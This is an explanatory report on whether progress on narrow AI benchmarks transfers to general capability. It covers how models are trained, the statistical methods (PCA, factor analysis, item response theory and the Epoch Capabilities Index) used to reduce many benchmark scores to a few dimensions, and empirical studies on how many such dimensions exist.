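# Does progress on narrow benchmarks transfer to general capability, and how can it be tested?

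## What would it mean for progress on a benchmark to transfer?

Researchers compare AI models mostly by using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several thousand multiple-choice questions or a few hundred programming problems whose solutions a computer can run. A capability is what a model can do across a whole class of tasks, and a benchmark score is one imperfect sign of it. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), AI researchers mostly report the two as if they were the same thing, so a good score on a set of mathematics problems is reported as "mathematical reasoning". But people who want to use a model for mathematics will give it problems that are not in any test.

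How impressive a rising score is depends largely on transfer, which is a change in performance on one kind of task that comes from training on another kind. Transfer can be positive (training on algebra makes a model better at physics), zero, or negative (the same training makes it worse at poetry). The way developers train models helps explain why it is hard to predict which of these will happen.

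### How developers build a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and is trained in stages.

In pre-training, a model receives an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts the next token at every position. Training adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. This lowers the loss, which is the average of $-\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over all positions $t$. If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/4 every time, its loss would be $\log 4$ and its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would be 4, meaning the model would be as unsure as if it were picking among four equally likely tokens. The objective measures only how well the model predicts text, so the model learns arithmetic,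 French or contract law only to the extent that they help it do that.

A pre-trained model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model to imitate worked examples. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes, train the model to assign a high probability to each response given its instruction.

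Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples, because the model trains on its own attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, an automatic check gives each attempt a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. If the model writes eight solutions to 17 × 24 and three end in 408, training makes solutions like those three more probable, including their intermediate steps, which nobody has graded. The RLVR objective in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also penalizes straying too far from a reference version of the model.

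RLVR works only where outputs can be checked. The same guide lists mathematics, code that can be run against tests, formal proofs, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that creative writing and open-ended dialogue fall outside this group. Customers also want help with many tasks that can't be checked, so how far the gains spread beyond the checkable subjects matters a lot commercially.

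The later stages of training can add a lot. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) looks at a longer run of OpenAI's loss figures and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pre-training. These figures don't show whether progress transferred. The jump from 127 to 149 could have happened because OpenAI trained o3 on a few checkable subjects and everything else improved, or because it trained o3 on a very large number of subjects, one by one.

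### How answers become a score

The simplest benchmarks are multiple-choice. MMLU, a test of knowledge across academic subjects released in 2020, offers four options per question, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2 and 43.9% for GPT-3, the best model of that year. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$. Under that assumption, GPT-3 knew about a quarter of the answers and GPT-2 about a tenth. High scores are also hard to interpret. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers every valid question correctly can expect to score only about 93%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The 3.8-point gap may hide a large difference in ability, because GPT-4's score was already close to the maximum.

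Newer benchmarks are designed to more closely resemble a job. APEX-Agents, for example, uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, each with a prompt, a simulated work environment and a grading rubric. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the environments typically contain many files and applications irrelevant to the task. The model has to find what it needs, and a grader checks each rubric item. This is closer to what an employer cares about, but the benchmark is still a finite set of tasks that someone chose.

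### Correlation, causal transfer and predictive validity

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model was state-of-the-art on nineteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A reader could take such a table as evidence for any of three claims, some of which are much better supported than others.

One meaning of transfer is that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at others. This claim about correlation is well supported. The usual method is to rank the models that have scores on both of two benchmarks and compute the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed orders. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports positive correlations between every pair of twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard of frontier models, with an average of 0.79. Whether one general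 factor explains these correlations is a further question. Some of the agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. Such models differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI cautions, so a benchmark with sparse results spread over a long period will correlate with nearly everything.

Causal transfer means that training a model on one subject makes it better at another. To test for it, a developer could take a base model, meaning the model before the training under study, train it on mathematics, change nothing else, and measure whether it gets better at legal questions. Comparing finished models from different companies cannot settle the question, because they also differ in size, data, date and other ways. A trend over time cannot settle it either. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale that combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice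 as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI observes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The timing is suggestive, but the laboratories could have produced the same acceleration by running reinforcement learning on many subjects at once, with no transfer between them.

The third claim is that scores predict how useful a model will be outside tests. Psychologists call this predictive validity, and Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the term to AI benchmarks. The evidence for it is mixed. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own office and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models met 65% of the rubric on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all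 of their work if a human had submitted it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a repeat with newer models in which none met the standard, not even the two at the top of the ECI. Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work arises partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. RLVR has the same bias, so training and testing may both focus on a narrow part of what people do at work.

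An invented example shows how correlation can hold while causal transfer fails. A company turned its old model, A, into a new one, B, by running three separate training programmes in a row, and gave the model three tests after each programme.

| | Algebra | Translation | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| after algebra training | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| after translation training | 70 | 75 | 30 |
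| after spreadsheet training (Model B) | 70 | 75 | 60 |

Outsiders normally see only the top and bottom rows. B beats A on all three tests, so the correlation between every pair of tests is 1. Two models are too few for this to mean much, but a hundred models from companies that all work this way would also give high correlations. The middle rows show that there was no transfer, because algebra training raised the algebra score by 30 points and left the other two unchanged. If the company had run only the algebra programme, and translation and spreadsheets had risen to 75 and 60 as a side effect, the top and bottom rows would be the same and only the middle rows would differ.

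Transfer can also occur when correlations between test scores are weak. If algebra training helps translation a little, but the companies that focus most on algebra do little translation training, algebra and translation scores may hardly correlate across companies. Scores can also predict usefulness without any transfer, provided the developer has trained the model in the skill the customer needs. For an accountant who uses Model B for spreadsheets, it doesn't matter whether algebra training contributed to that skill.

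### AlphaGo and the early language models

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game go, is an extreme case of progress that did not transfer. It was superhuman at go, but as Epoch AI puts it in the Claudiness essay, "it was nonsense to ask it to do anything else". It could not play chess even badly, or summarise a newspaper article.

Before language models, translation, summarisation and judging whether a review is favourable were separate research problems, each with its own specialised systems. Even the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, was first proposed in 2017 for machine translation. Kearns traces what happened next. In 2018 McCann and colleagues proposed that many of these problems could be written as question-and-answer pairs, which turns each of them into a case of predicting text. A year later Radford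 and colleagues found that larger models trained on internet text seemed to improve on all of them. Models trained to predict the next token soon beat specialised systems across the field, although nobody had trained them for those tasks individually.

Early language models showed that training with one simple objective on very broad data can produce broad ability. Internet text contains translations, summaries, arguments and solved equations, so a model that learns to predict it well gets some practice at each. Because this training was never narrow, its success does not quite show that narrow training now spreads to other abilities when it used not to. RLVR on mathematics is a mixed case because it applies narrow training to a broad model. We can't predict whether its gains will transfer from either the earlier narrow systems or the early language models.

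Opinions differ on how much current models still rely on the breadth they get from pre-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques now used are mostly "*harnessing*" an intelligence that comes from training one general predictor on a very large corpus. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, agrees that pre-training loss is an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. In use, the newest models are plainly general but still uneven. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be close to most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind them in some important areas.

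### Fungibility and what hangs on it

Money is fungible because a sum saved for rent will also buy food. AI abilities are fungible to the degree that effort spent on improving one also improves others. To make this more exact, suppose a developer starts from the same base model each time, spends a fixed budget on training in skill $i$, and records the gain $g_{ij}$ in every skill $j$ in a table. The entries $g_{ii}$ are direct gains and the rest are transfer. Abilities are not fungible at all if every transfer entry is zero, and they are perfectly fungible if every row is the same, because then it makes no difference which skill the developer trains. In the invented case above, the row for algebra was (30, 0, 0) in the version without transfer and (30, 25, 30) in the other. Points on different tests are not equivalent, so such figures support only rough comparisons.

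Epoch AI describes the two extremes as possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, but the costs of improving them differ. In a contingent world, Epoch AI writes, each percentage point on each benchmark "must be paid for". Capabilities could keep improving across the board, but only while growth and investment let developers keep paying. In a deep world, some of that improvement would come at no extra cost.

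Fungibility also affects how to read a leaderboard. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks alone. If abilities were perfectly fungible, a gap like that would be noise or would soon disappear, and a buyer could rely on the overall score. To the extent that they are not, a firm that wants a model for programming should look at the software engineering score. Zhu recommends comparing models released around the same time, because a ranking of models released months apart largely reflects their release dates.

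Transfer matters most for abilities that nobody has tested, or that nobody wants a model to have. If fungibility is high, a strong score in mathematics and coding would be a warning about biology and hacking too, and a developer could not keep a model harmless simply by leaving dangerous subjects out of its later training. If fungibility is low, ordinary scores would be little evidence of danger or safety, and a middling general score would be no reassurance about a model specially trained to attack computer networks. Evaluators currently test for such dangers directly instead of inferring them from general scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, describes assessments in which novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, so that evaluators can measure how much the model raises their rate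 of success. Epoch AI likewise compares models on cybersecurity separately from its general index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that on cybersecurity the best open-weight model, one that anybody can download and retrain, scores about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Direct tests are slow and expensive, and strong evidence of transfer would help evaluators decide which models need them most urgently.

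## How are many benchmark scores reduced to a few dimensions?

The easiest evidence to obtain on whether AI abilities are correlated is models' existing benchmark scores. A table of these scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, contains thousands of numbers, too many to interpret by eye. Psychologists faced the same problem with batteries of mental tests over a century ago, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods. Each method replaces the many columns with a few, and its assumptions limit what the result can show.

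### From scores to components

Raw scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, scores run from 1% to 91% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test, but only from 0% to 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. An analysis of the raw scores would mostly reflect variation on OTIS Mock AIME. The analyst therefore standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean. On a test with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, a score of 80 becomes +1 and a score of 50 becomes −0.5. The standardised scores on every benchmark have a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1.

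To get the correlation between tests $a$ and $b$, the analyst multiplies each model's two standardised scores $z$ and averages the products over all $n$ models:

$$r_{ab} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} z_{ma}\,z_{mb}$$

A model that is above average on both tests, or below average on both, pushes $r$ up. This $r$ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The relation between two benchmarks is often curved because scores flatten out as models approach full marks, so Epoch AI uses rank correlations. The correlation matrix is a square table of the correlations between all pairs of tests, with 1s on the diagonal.

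Principal component analysis (PCA) finds weighted sums of the standardised scores that vary as much as possible from model to model. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variance. The first component is the sum with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests. Each component's weights $w$ solve $Rw = \lambda w$, where $R$ is the correlation matrix and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the component's variance. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests $k$, so a component's share of the total variance is $\lambda/k$.

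Take an invented battery of three tests. Algebra and geometry correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with writing at 0.3.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Share of variance | 63% | 27% | 10% |
| Loading of algebra | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Loading of geometry | 0.88 | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Loading of writing | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0 |

A test's loading on a component is defined here as the test's weight in that component multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which equals the correlation between the test and the component. The squared loading is the share of the test's variance that the component explains, so the first component explains about 78% of the variance in algebra but only 35% of the variance in writing.

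The second component distinguishes models that write better than their mathematics scores would suggest from those that write worse. Writing has a minus sign in this component because the component has to be uncorrelated with the first, on which all three tests load positively. In this battery, models that are good at mathematics are also better at writing on average, so the minus sign doesn't mean that they write badly.

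### What "variance explained" depends on

Suppose that all $k$ tests correlate with one another at the same value $r$. By symmetry, the first component weights every test equally, at $1/\sqrt{k}$. Its variance is then the sum of every entry in the correlation matrix divided by $k$. There are $k$ ones and $k(k-1)$ copies of $r$, so

$$\lambda_1 = 1 + (k-1)r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda_1}{k} = r + \frac{1-r}{k}.$$

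Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an eigenvalue of 12.7, or about 75% of the variance. The finding that one component explains three quarters of the variance therefore adds almost no information beyond the typical correlation.

Real correlations are not all equal, but the formula is usually close. For 19 tests with a mean correlation of 0.64, it gives a first eigenvalue of 12.5, and Kearns reports 11.7. (With the same matrix the true value could not be below the formula's, so the two figures must come from slightly different ones. The 0.64 is an average of rank correlations.)

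The share of variance explained by the first component also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.2, the first component explains 60% of the variance with two benchmarks but only 22% with fifty. Even with four uncorrelated benchmarks, it explains 25%. Percentages from studies with different numbers of benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

Positive loadings on the first component also add little. If every pair of tests is positively correlated (a positive manifold), it is a theorem that the first component's weights all have the same sign. A large first component also mostly follows from the positive manifold, so the three results are largely one finding.

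### Factor analysis

Some of the variation in a benchmark's scores belongs to that benchmark alone. Its instructions may confuse certain models, or its grader may reject correct answers in the wrong format. Factor analysis separates this from what the tests share. For one model, with standardised scores $x$, it assumes

$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $f$ holds the model's values on a small number of factors, $L$ holds the loadings, and $e$ holds a separate error for each test. Kearns points out that PCA, read as a model of common causes, amounts to the same equation with $e$ set to zero. Anything peculiar to one benchmark then has to go into the components.

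When all correlations among $k$ tests equal $r$, the difference between the methods can be calculated exactly. A single factor with a loading of $\sqrt{r}$ on every test reproduces the correlations and accounts for a share $r$ of the variance. The first principal component accounts for $r + (1-r)/k$ because it also includes some test-specific variation. For 17 tests correlated at 0.73, the gap is under two percentage points, so the choice of method hardly matters. For three tests correlated at 0.3, the factor accounts for 30% of the variance and the component for 53%.

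Factor analysis and PCA can give very different results for the algebra, geometry and writing battery. A single factor with loadings of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.36 reproduces all three correlations, since $0.84 \times 0.84 \approx 0.7$ and $0.84 \times 0.36 \approx 0.3$. In this model, writing shares only 13% of its variance with the other tests, the rest is specific to the writing test, and there is no second dimension. PCA found a second component with 27% of the variance in the same data. The perfect fit is no evidence for a single factor, because three loadings are just enough to match three correlations. If the battery had several writing tests that correlated strongly with one another, one factor would no longer fit and a second would appear.

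Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In the exploratory form, a researcher estimates every loading and then looks for a sensible name for each factor. In the confirmatory form, the researcher decides beforehand which tests each factor may affect, sets the other loadings to zero and checks whether the model fits the data. This is a harder test of a theory, because the chosen grouping may not fit.

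### How many dimensions exceed chance

PCA always returns as many components as there are tests, and some will look substantial by chance. If 40 models were scored on 17 unrelated tests, the sample correlations would still not be exactly zero, and the first component would capture the strongest accidental pattern. For $k$ unrelated tests and $n$ models, a standard approximation for the largest eigenvalue is $(1+\sqrt{k/n})^2$, which is about 2.7 here. So in a table of this size, a component with an eigenvalue of 2, or 12% of the variance, would not be evidence of a real dimension.

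Horn's parallel analysis (1965) replaces the approximation with simulation. The analyst generates many random tables with the same number of rows and columns as the real one and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst then compares the largest real eigenvalue with the typical largest random one, the second with the second, and so on, and keeps the components whose real eigenvalues are larger.

Kearns ran parallel analysis on 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and kept five factors. With that many models, the noise threshold falls to about 1.1, so the test can detect very small dimensions. In Kearns's final model, two of the five factors together account for only about 9% of the shared variance. A dimension that passes the test is probably not an accident of sampling, but it may still be unimportant.

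Parallel analysis also treats the models as independent draws, but many entries on public leaderboards are lightly modified copies of a few popular models. Kearns mentions an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that cut 3,862 leaderboard models to 591, partly to remove such redundancy. Because near-copies add little independent information, a threshold simulated from the full number of rows is too low.

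### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA and factor analysis work best when every model has taken every test. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of answering a question correctly depends only on the student's ability $\theta$ minus the question's difficulty $\beta$:

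$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when ability equals difficulty. A second version multiplies $\theta - \beta$ by a slope, because some questions separate strong from weak students more sharply than others. A third adds a guessing floor $c$, so the curve starts at $c$ instead of 0. With five answer options and $c = 0.2$, a student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 60% chance of getting it right.

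Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the version with a slope to whole benchmarks, and their model became the basis of the ECI. They treat a benchmark's average score as if it were the result on one question, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big),$$

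where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI sets abstract visual puzzles.

| | Slope | Score at ECI 140 | Score at ECI 150 | ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 |
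| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 |

For a model with an ECI of 150, the predicted score on ARC-AGI is $1/(1+e^{-0.21 \times (150 - 145.4)}) = 1/(1+e^{-0.966}) = 0.72$. The last column also follows from the formula. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the ECIs that give these two scores are $2\ln 4/\alpha_b$ apart.

The slope largely reflects how varied a benchmark's questions are. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a thousand questions of equal difficulty will separate models near that level very well and other models hardly at all. Varying their difficulty gives some information about a much wider range of models, but less about those at any one level.

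The ECI assumes a single dimension. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. The existence of the index is therefore not evidence for a single general ability. The relevant evidence is how far the scores lie from those the formula predicts.

### Putting old and new benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two before the best models approach full marks. Ho and colleagues wanted a scale that would stay useful for longer. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible pairs. They then estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so newer models don't rank higher by design.

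Epoch AI can place old and new models on one scale because some models have scores on both old and new tests. In one of its published samples, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 17% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and GPT-5 scores 87% on OTIS Mock AIME. These two models have no test in common in the sample. But Gemini 1.5 Flash has scores on both tests, 82% on GSM8K and 4% on OTIS Mock AIME, which shows how much harder the second test is. Chains of comparisons like this let Epoch AI put Llama 2 7B at 98 and GPT-5 at 150 on the scale.

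This link is weaker than it looks because all five models in the sample with scores on both tests got over 80% on the easy one and under 10% on the hard one. These scores are on the flat ends of the two curves, where a small change in score corresponds to a large change in estimated capability. Other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty help fill the gap, but the estimated distance between the oldest and newest models still depends a good deal on the assumed shape of the curve.

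Benchmark scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the capability scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double every capability and difficulty and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The size of this 20-point gap is purely a convention, since the same gap was about 0.8 units on the original scale.

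Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fitting method, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability along with a best estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and uses each model's best score across settings such as the amount of reasoning. Because all the values are fitted together, a model's ECI can shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models.

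### Missing scores, floors and ceilings

PCA needs a complete table, so missing scores have to be filled in. When Epoch AI ran PCA on the data behind the ECI, it kept only models with at least eight scores and estimated each missing score from the five models with the most similar results, giving the closest ones the most weight. It first converted each score $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the two ends of the scale so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%. Because the filled-in scores are based on patterns in the existing scores and add no new information about the models, they probably make the data look more one-dimensional than complete testing would.

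An alternative is to compute each correlation from the models that have scores on both tests. Epoch AI does this for its correlation matrix and requires at least five shared models per pair of tests. That minimum is very low, because with five models, two unrelated tests will have a rank correlation of 0.9 or more by chance about one time in 24.

Item response models can skip missing scores, but they can't correct for why the scores are missing. Developers may publish only flattering results, and few people spend money running a frontier model on an old, easy test. Epoch AI tries to limit selective publication by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

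Sparse data becomes a bigger problem when researchers estimate several abilities at once. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) replaced the single capability with four capability axes, each with its own loading on every benchmark. Its table of scores, which included groups of human test-takers, was only 6% full. Many combinations of abilities and loadings explained the scores equally well, and repeated runs produced different axes. The axes became consistent across runs only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and that each new release in a model family is likely to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

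Guessing raises the lowest scores on a benchmark and faulty questions limit the highest, as they do on MMLU. Epoch AI adjusts for guessing by moving the chance score to zero, so a raw 40% on a test with four options becomes 20%. It also adjusts for known errors. It put the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath's main tiers at 43%, so the highest possible score was 57%, and a raw 40% becomes 70%. If nobody knows the error rate, faulty questions may look like extremely hard ones in the fit. Almost every model scores near zero on new benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result.

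### Does capability have a natural unit?

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, distinguishes scales by the statements they support. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense. The ECI is not a ratio scale, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* treats it as an interval scale, on which a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

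Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that these intervals come from the assumed curve and not from the models. With the logistic curve, a rise from 70% to 90% on a benchmark represents about 1.6 times as much progress as a rise from 50% to 70%. With a straight line, the two rises would represent equal progress. We can't tell from the data which is right. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted as well as the logistic curve, explaining 87% of the variance in scores against 86%. Lewis adds that if each benchmark may have a differently shaped curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

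Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in practice, since any reasonable curve gives much the same broad picture. The larger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. Since 2024, researchers have released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The ECI also began to rise faster at that time. The index may have shifted towards the skills that reasoning models are best at, in which case part of the acceleration comes from the change in tests. Lewis calls this consistent with the data but far from proven.

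The Stanford AIMS Lab offers a partial answer. Unlike a person, an AI model can attempt the same question hundreds of times as if for the first time, so researchers can estimate its probability of success directly. If success depends on ability minus difficulty, those probabilities must follow certain rules, which researchers can test. For example, a question that is harder than another for one model must be harder for every model. The ECI's curves break the equivalent rule for benchmarks, because ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML at an ECI score of 140 but easier at 150. To satisfy the rule, Epoch AI would have to restrict the index to benchmarks with nearly identical slopes. Even then, as Lewis argues, the unit would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and its relation to broader capability would still be unknown.

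The objection only slightly weakens claims about which of two models is ahead, but it is more serious for claims about how fast models are improving. For transfer, it matters most when researchers want to measure how much training on one skill improves another. They can tell whether algebra training helps translation at all by checking whether the translation score rises. But to say that translation gained half as much as algebra, they need a unit that means the same thing on both tests, and no current method provides one.

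## Do the scores show one dimension or several?

Almost every analysis of benchmark scores finds one large dimension on which nearly all the tests load positively. It usually accounts for 50% to 90% of the variance. Researchers disagree about how much structure remains, and they count between one and eight dimensions. Some of the disagreement is about the models themselves, but much of it comes from the choice of models, tests and the rule for when to stop adding dimensions.

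### Early studies, 2023 and 2024

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of language-model tests. Burnell and colleagues believed it was the first study of this kind. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and included several versions of GPT-3. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. Burnell and colleagues chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%).

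These shares come from a rotated solution, which can hide a dominant dimension. For a given number of factors, many sets of loadings fit the data equally well. Rotation selects a set in which each test loads mainly on one factor, and this splits whatever all the tests have in common across the factors. The common part then appears as correlations between the factors, which were 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22 here.

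The three-factor model also fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 out of 1 on a standard index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, produced nearly the same three factors. But the language-modelling factor might not have appeared if all the models had been trained to follow instructions, or if the battery had contained no raw-text tasks. The tasks that loaded on this factor measured how well a model predicts raw text, and instruction training tends to make models worse at that. In this sample, instruction training correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and at +0.44 with reasoning.

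In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied a much larger sample of 591 models from a public leaderboard, with scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50%.

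It is too early to conclude that abilities are more strongly correlated in models than in people. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, and the three that covered subject knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. None tested spatial ability, which full test batteries for people include. Ilić and Gignac note that the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. They also point out that a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable and raises the correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation between models' scores was 0.63. Comparing that figure with the one for verbal tests in people would close most of the gap, although the six short tests covered a narrower mix of subjects, mostly mathematics and history.

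Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one, as in theories of human intelligence: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), subject knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model didn't fit well either. The model that fit had a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. They chose this model after seeing the data, so it needs to be confirmed on a new sample.

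Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to predict what larger models could do without paying to train them. They ran PCA on the scores of 77 pre-trained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. They interpreted the second as reasoning and the third as programming. If the eight tests contributed equally to the total variance, the second and third components together explained only about as much as 1.4 tests. Parallel analysis would have discarded the third and probably the second.

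Small components can still help with prediction. Ruan and colleagues used only weaker models to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on two tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Programming ability, which a single general score would have hidden, mattered most in that prediction.

In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) found much the same pattern in Danish, which has far less training text than English. They tested 83 models on eight kinds of task, including answering questions from the Danish citizenship test, summarizing news and judging the mood of tweets. The first component explained 75% of the variance, and two different rules for choosing the number of factors each kept one. The resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with the preferences of Danish speakers, who compared 18 of the models blind.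 Its correlation with two English-language leaderboards was only about 0.5, though few models appeared on both. Some of this general factor may be knowledge of Danish, because all eight tasks require it and a first component captures whatever the tasks have in common.

### Newer models

More recent data also show a strong first dimension. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. If these were quite separate abilities, mathematics tests should agree with one another much more than with coding tests. The difference turned out to be small. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, with 0.73 overall. (The summary in Epoch AI's newsletter gives the number of benchmarks as 15, while the full write-up has both 15 and 17.)

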